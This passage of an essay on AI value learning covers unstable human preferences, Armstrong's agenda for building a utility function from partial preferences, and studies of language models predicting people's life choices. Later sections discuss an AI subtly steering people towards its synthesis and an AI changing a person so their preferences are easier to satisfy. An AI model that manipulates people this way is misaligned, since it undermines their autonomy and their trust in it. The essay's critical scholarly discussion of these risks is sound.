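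This sorting involved judgement and relied on the content of the exchange as well as the scores. The team reserved "non-attitude" for content that gives nobody a plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is close to true by definition. The greeting's ratings may also have varied because people in PRISM rated replies from several chatbots side by side, so the same "Hi there!" could look good beside some replies and dull beside others. All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the figure of 25 of 44 doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

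Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, for 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so the inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. However, a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent, and removing the others also removes people with more permissive views. The choice of raters therefore matters a good deal, but the flips don't show which verdict was right. The team did not test whether filtering the raters produces a better-trained model.

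Consistency is also a limited test, because people can give perfectly consistent answers while interpreting the question differently. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another may take it to mean "comforting".

### The case that there is nothing to learn

Critics of value learning can turn this evidence into a short argument:

1. Value learning needs a state that exists before the question and survives rewording.
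2. On many questions, people have no such state.
3. So on those questions, value learning has nothing to learn.

The conclusion is narrower than eliminativism, which denies that people have preferences about anything. Eliminativism would require premise 2 to cover every question, and the psychologist Nick Chater defends a claim almost that broad in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no inner store of beliefs and motives to consult. The brain improvises an answer so quickly that the answer seems to have been there all along, much as people seem to see a whole scene in detail when their eyes take in only a small part of it sharply. On this view, asking for someone's true motives is like asking for Anna Karenina's, because there is nothing to discover beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires, whereas Chater relies mostly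 on psychological experiments, including those on choice blindness.

Chater argues that people aren't chaotic because each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, so they build up habits of thought. But those memories exist before the next question and help produce the answer to it. An AI could learn something from them even if they are not preferences in the everyday sense.

They might not deserve much deference, though. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students to consider payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different unpleasant sounds, in rising or falling order. For the last sound, students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had started at 10 asked for 45, even though the amount just suggested was 10 cents for the first group and 90 for the second. If an AI is the first to ask a person about some subject,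 its question may set the precedent that it later reports as the person's preference.

### Does experience reveal a settled preference?

Plott rejects premise 2. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. Under this hypothesis, people's early answers are impulsive, and the experiments mostly record those.

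The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. Some can be filled in exactly one way, for example by reflection or more information. Others can be filled in several ways, and nothing settles which. Plott thinks most gaps are of the first kind. If he is right, different starting points should lead to the same preferences.

In one test, trading did not remove the effect of an arbitrary starting price. Ariely and colleagues put 53 students into eight small markets, where they bid for payment to listen to an unpleasant sound. Bids converged within each market, but the gap between markets with different starting prices remained. For a minute of noise, bids averaged 67 cents in markets that began with a suggestion of 10 cents and $2.11 in those that began with a dollar. Ioannidis and colleagues also found that trading pulled people's valuations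 of wine towards those of their trading partners. They point out that this may be reasonable, since other people's offers are evidence of the shop price. Whether or not it is reasonable, this convergence does not show that people discovered a preference they already had.

Plott's view is better supported for everyday preferences. Nearly all the business students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security numbers. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs of bets to produce reversals and gave the bets in each pair almost the same average payout. If the safe bet had paid $40 instead of $4, presumably hardly anyone would have priced it below the long shot.

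### Must a preference come before the question?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives a reason to doubt premise 1. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning a judgement that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Making this judgement takes work, so a person may well do it only when a question comes up, and the result is still a real preference.

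Hausman's account also gives a reason to discount some answers. One student in the 1971 experiment defended a high price for a bet with a small chance of winning by noting that the price was less than half of the possible winnings. When the experimenter pointed out that the chance of winning was much lower than half, the student admitted not having thought about the odds. On Hausman's account, that price didn't express a preference, because the student set it without considering something they cared about.

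Francesco Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019) treats preferences as dispositions to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, whatever mechanism produces them. Just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, a person can be disposed to choose the safe bet before anyone offers it. A preference in this sense can exist before the question is asked, but it need not stay the same when the question is reworded. The student in the transcript was disposed both to choose the safe bet and to put a higher price on the long shot.

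An AI could learn both dispositions and the process that produces them. That process follows rules, since Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict from the amounts at stake which pairs of bets would produce the most reversals. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this point when they say that picking A over B in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference and be worth training on.

The difficulty is deciding which contexts to count. Suppose someone always picks the safe bet when choosing between two bets, but always puts a higher price on the long shot. They favour the safe bet in 75% of answers if three-quarters of the questions are choices, and in 25% if three-quarters are about prices, so the percentage depends on the designer's mix of questions. An AI could predict these answers by learning how people construct them, but to give the person the better bet it would also need an assumption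 about which answer to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows the need for the same kind of normative assumption, even though their model assumes a settled reward function.

### How far the argument reaches

Premise 2 is well supported for close choices between options with different strengths, and for prices and scores, where people may know which of two things they prefer without knowing by how much. It is also plausible for things people have never had to think about. Chater's view requires it to hold for all preferences, which the evidence doesn't show.

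Instability doesn't affect every question about values either. Most of the people in PluriHarms gave similar scores to equivalent requests, and someone can be quite sure that sabotaging a reactor is wrong without having a settled view on whether to rate it 85 or 100. How close the options are and how much thought a person has given them seem to predict instability better than whether the question involves values. Designers can check for instability by asking a question in more than one form, and they would need to do the same with the short hypothetical questions that Armstrong proposes.

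## Constructing a utility function instead of discovering one

Armstrong responded to his theorem by looking for preferences somewhere other than behaviour. In 2019 he published a research agenda for combining the small comparisons people make in their heads into a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every possible outcome. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the agenda, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that the agenda would lead to safe AI and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

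### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what an observer can gain by looking inside an agent. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, Alice can pay $50 to stay in a hand and compete for a $100 pot. Her cards give her a 70% chance of winning, so staying in is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = $55 on average, but she folds. She may want money and have misjudged her chances, or she may have judged them correctly and wanted her opponent to win, and an observer can't tell which by watching her play more hands.

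Suppose someone can trace how Alice reached her decision. One part of her thinking put her chance of winning at 20%, which makes staying in worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −$20, and another part ranked winning the pot above losing it. In that case the fold was a mistake. If the first part had put the chance at 70% and the second had ranked her opponent's win above her own, the fold would have been a kindness.

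The observer still has to assume that the ranking in Alice's head is what she wants. Armstrong accepts that this is a normative assumption. It also implies that two people who would behave identically in every situation could want different things, which some philosophers reject.

### From mental models to a utility function

The agenda starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, in which a person compares two situations along one dimension within their own mental model, holding everything else fixed. One of his examples is "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged." Each partial preference has a weight that measures how strongly the person holds it.

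At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so the AI has to ask for more, or work out what the person would say if asked. Because a question can create a preference that wasn't there before, Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind or walk them through a long argument. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example that goes beyond this limit, which is whether ten firefighters should save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame if there is a 10% chance that all of them die. Most people can't answer that from a single mental model, and the chain of reasoning it sets off mixes several preferences together.

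Short questions limit persuasion, but their wording can still affect the answer, as it did with Lichtenstein and Slovic's short questions about bets. Armstrong's partial remedy is to ask each question in many phrasings and record both the average weight and how much it varies.

The AI must then connect the person's concepts to the world. If someone wishes to be rich, something in their brain stands for "rich". Armstrong proposes identifying it by checking which internal states predict which external facts. He doesn't claim to have a way of reading these states today. Future brain scans might help, and until then the AI could rely on psychology and on what people say when they have little reason to lie.

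Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft in general. Some concepts don't extend well, so if someone likes "natural" products, the AI might instead use what the word usually suggests to that person, such as "healthy" and "non-polluting". The AI gives less weight to comparisons about extreme situations, because people's concepts are least reliable there.

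The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up. Armstrong expects most conflicts to allow a compromise, and suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. He treats some preferences about one's own identity separately. For example, wanting to understand black holes oneself is different from wanting somebody to understand them, and a large gain elsewhere might not make up for losing the first preference.

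People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how much weight to give them. These raise or lower the weights before the final sum. Being more abstract doesn't automatically give a meta-preference priority, so a vague wish to follow some ethical system need not override a strong love for a particular person.

The last step is to check the result for disasters. The sum itself gives some protection, since nearly everyone has a strong preference against killing everyone. Armstrong also wants designers to test the process in simulated environments and perhaps to keep a final human veto.

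### A worked example

Sam, who locks the biscuits away each morning and eats them later, is a simple example. Suppose short questions reveal two partial preferences: to eat a biscuit for the taste, with weight 3, and to leave it for health, with weight 2. Let $x$ be the utility of eating the biscuit minus the utility of leaving it.

In *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences*, each partial preference calls for a gap between two outcomes equal to its weight, and the best utility function is the one that comes closest to meeting all these demands. Taste calls for $x = 3$ and health for $x = -2$. The weight also measures how much it matters to get that gap right, so one can multiply each squared miss by its weight and look for the smallest total:

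$$E(x) = 3\,(3 - x)^2 + 2\,(-2 - x)^2$$

The minimum is at $x = 1$, which is 3 − 2. For any two directly opposed weights, the minimum is at their difference, because $(w_1^2 - w_2^2)/(w_1 + w_2) = w_1 - w_2$. An AI using this utility function would offer Sam the biscuit.

Sam also wishes to be less influenced by cravings. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies Armstrong's method to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. Each of the robot's meta-preferences can change the weight of an ordinary preference by up to the meta-preference's own weight. By the same rule, if Sam's wish has weight 2, the weight on taste falls from 3 to 1, and $x$ becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The AI now helps Sam keep the biscuits locked away. A wish of weight 3 or more would remove taste from the sum.

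The theorem left open whether the lock or the eating was Sam's mistake. Here the designers use Sam's own meta-preference to settle the question, having assumed that meta-preferences should settle it.

### Why a utility function, and why construct it

Armstrong doesn't think people have utility functions. He wants to build one because utility functions tend to survive when an agent can modify itself, while other preferences tend to drift. He expects human preferences to become stable before long in any case, and would rather start from a deliberate synthesis than leave the result to drift. A utility function is also easier to move from one agent to another.

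One reader of the agenda agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but doubted that a utility function was the right form for it. Designers might want a robot that accepts correction, for example, which is a property of how the robot makes decisions. Translating that property into a score for states of the world takes several steps, and each could introduce errors. The reader conceded that a utility function might still be what makes the result stable, which leaves a trade-off between stability and a faithful description of what people care about.

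Armstrong also says he is constructing the utility function, not discovering it. Some moral theories hold that a correct one already exists, but he finds that none offers a workable way to identify it, and he thinks it would be dangerous to build an AI on the assumption that one of these theories will. If the person is bigoted, the utility function constructed from their preferences will be bigoted too, though it should filter out preferences that rest on factual errors. For example, if a person wants to date someone only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, the AI should promote their happiness and steer them away from the date.

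Wei Dai, commenting on an earlier sketch of the method, objected that the method commits everyone to one view of ethics. He argued that if there is a true moral theory, a synthesis of people's existing preferences might leave only a small part of the universe's resources to be used according to it, which would be terrible. Armstrong replied that he would defer to a moral theory if someone defined it clearly and gave compelling reasons for it, but that moral realism had come to seem less coherent as he worked on the subject, a reply that will satisfy only people who already share his doubts.

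Armstrong similarly argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, much like Dennett's intentional stance, and not a fact about the world. People share an instinct for telling goals from mistakes, so the distinction feels to them like something they discovered. An AI without that instinct could predict everyone perfectly and conclude that people are fully rational, and he thinks it would not be wrong.

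A reader called Veedrac answered with an analogy to temperature. The choice of scale is arbitrary, and a scale could even run backwards, but some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, a person really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, whatever numbers a model assigns. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not attribute any specific preferences to people, and that it is enough for people to define their preferences using their own empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac's point is hard to deny for agony, but it helps less with Sam, who feels both the craving and the regret, because the feelings don't determine how much weight each should get.

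Another reader of the agenda went further than Armstrong, arguing that the utility function exists in the AI's model of the person and not in the person. The reader concluded that once designers have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the answer against, and that the task is to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising preferences. But when the reader worried about having to tell the public that humans have no actual preferences, Armstrong suggested saying that they have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the AI looks for a good approximation covering the contradictions and uncertainties.

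The difference affects what can count as an error. On Armstrong's wording, an AI makes a factual mistake if it reports a craving of weight 3 when Sam's mental models contain no such craving. There is no similar fact about whether −1 is the correct total, because the total depends on rules for combining weights that somebody had to choose.

### Objections to the construction

Those rules can change the answer. Armstrong's toy model includes a possible meta-preference about the synthesis itself, which reduces each weight by its standard deviation so that unsteady preferences count for less. Leave aside Sam's wish about cravings, and suppose the weight on taste varies a lot with the time of day (standard deviation 1.5) while the weight on health hardly varies (0.2). The standard method gives $x = 3 - 2 = 1$, and the cautious version gives $x = 1.5 - 1.8 = -0.3$. The toy model mixes the two according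 to the weight of the meta-preference and a default weight for the standard method. If the meta-preference has weight 2, a default weight of 1 gives

$$x = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-0.3)}{1 + 2} \approx 0.13$$

and a default of 0.5 gives −0.04. Whether Sam gets a biscuit then depends on a number the designers picked.

Armstrong found an oddity of this kind in his own example. The robot had no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and one anywhere else, so the method set the average value of each group to zero. The method therefore rated some positions on the belt as good, although the robot disliked every move along it.

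He replies that the synthesis only has to be adequate. He hopes that all reasonable choices lead to acceptable outcomes, partly because the future may offer enough resources to satisfy many preferences at once. This is plausible for biscuits, where a total near zero suggests that little is at stake. But a total near zero is weak reassurance when two strong preferences nearly cancel out, because the total depends on the scale in dispute.

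Extending partial preferences is harder than adding them. Wei Dai values positive conscious experiences but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and he doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but placed the problem in the earlier step of connecting concepts to the world, which moves the difficulty without reducing it. Even his robot has a similar problem when it encounters a purple cube. It could ignore the cube, treat it as a slightly inferior red one, or start using the spare bins for in-between objects, and its old preferences are consistent with all three.

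*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the plan has too many hand-designed parts, and compares it to early image recognition, where large models trained on a lot of data eventually beat hand-designed features. It also doubts the role of meta-preferences, since people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. In the discussion that followed, one participant proposed a simpler method in which the AI would find every plausible way of extending a person's values, invent cases where these extensions disagree, and ask the person about them. The critic replied that people's answers about situations far from ordinary life are contradictory and poorly thought out.

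People may also reject whatever the AI computes because a machine computed it. Armstrong takes this seriously and compares it to a preference to "reject any values computed by any process". He passes on Tim Genewein's suggestion to involve people in the construction so that they accept the result. More controversially, he also suggests that an AI might subtly steer people towards the synthesis if everyone were confident it was safe. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more.

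Genewein's suggestion has some recent support. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz et al., 2026) presents a method for expressing a model's inferences about a person's preferences in ordinary language that the person can edit. In head-to-head comparisons, participants preferred the method's profiles and judged its predictions more accurate. This support is limited, because accepting a profile is a smaller step than letting an AI act on it for life.

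Steering people is a more general danger. If an AI gets credit for satisfying Sam's preferences while it is still learning them, it can gain by changing Sam into someone easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix to their paper, where they describe it as a system overriding a person's reward function. Whether something counts as overriding depends on the decomposition. If an AI talks Sam out of locking the cupboard, it has overridden a wish to eat fewer biscuits under one decomposition, but under another it has cured a bad habit that kept Sam from eating more.

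The agenda fixes the target at one moment. The AI tries to satisfy the preferences that Sam had, or would have reported, at that time, so it gains nothing by changing Sam later. The drawback is that Sam's later changes of mind don't count either. Armstrong admits that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and that he has no full solution for preserving it.

### Can language models supply the judgement?

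In 2019 Armstrong thought that designers would have to deliberately build human judgement about goals and mistakes into an AI. By early 2023 he had found another possible source of that judgement. Stuart Russell, co-author of the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, had questioned whether the theorem mattered in practice. Nobody, he argued, would think that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose the game he won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong replied that context matters, since he had tried to lose to his young daughter at chess and sometimes failed.

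Armstrong then described two games to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In both, Kasparov made the same second-best queen move. When the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was his daughter, whom he was encouraging to play, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment. Armstrong concluded that language models had absorbed people's normative assumptions from text and could supply these assumptions, which the theorem shows cannot come from behaviour. He added that the words must still refer to the right things in the world and extend sensibly to new situations. One commenter pointed out that text rarely states people's goals, and is often inaccurate when it does.

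A few chess stories are weak evidence, but there is now a larger test. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered topics such as work, family and cause of death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, before publishing the human results. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

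Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between a person and GPT-5.4 was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. These correlations were higher partly because the model's answers were steadier than people's. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later picked the same life only 74% of the time. After adjusting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, each with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

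The model was less reliable about trade-offs. When it answered directly, it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45% more than people did, and when it reasoned first, about 127% more. Which story came first also affected its direct answers, about five times as strongly as it affected people's and in the opposite direction.

These results support Armstrong's hope for what is typical of a population, but less so for Sam in particular. The team estimates that about 20% of people truly prefer the life that the majority rejects, and giving GPT-5.4 a respondent's demographics and answers to eight questions about their attitudes did not meaningfully improve its performance. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) similarly found that when six newer models predicted how satisfied individual survey respondents were with their lives, the predictions varied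 much less from person to person than the real answers did.

The life-story study also makes a normative assumption, because its estimates treat each person as having a true preference about every pair and answering at random about 30% of the time. If people construct some of these preferences while reading, part of what the study counts as noise isn't random error. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model has learned people's preferences or their biases. A model may also add its own values, and *Value Leakage* (2026) argues that these silently shape its answers. Language models have made human judgement about goals much easier to obtain, but designers still have to decide when to trust it.

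### Changing the target

Other researchers would give up the search for a better utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences miss much of what human values mean, and that a single scale ignores the possibility that some values can't be traded against each other. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. An assistant that does Sam's shopping would follow norms for good assistants, perhaps including a rule to respect limits that clients set for themselves. It wouldn't need to know the true value of a biscuit to Sam. But many roles include serving the client's interests, and an assistant in such a role would still need some view of what Sam's interests are.

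Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep preferences but don't treat them as a fixed target. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and as changing through interaction, including with AI. An AI that people use every day will influence what they want, even if its designers don't intend it to. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern that influence over time, so that people's values stay coherent, free of manipulation and open to their own approval on reflection.

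This approach accounts for the moral growth that Armstrong's fixed moment leaves out. But it gives up his protection against an AI that benefits from changing people, so it needs a test that separates acceptable influence from manipulation. Approval after the fact can't be the whole test, because Sam may well approve whether an assistant gradually talks Sam out of wanting biscuits or into eating more of them.
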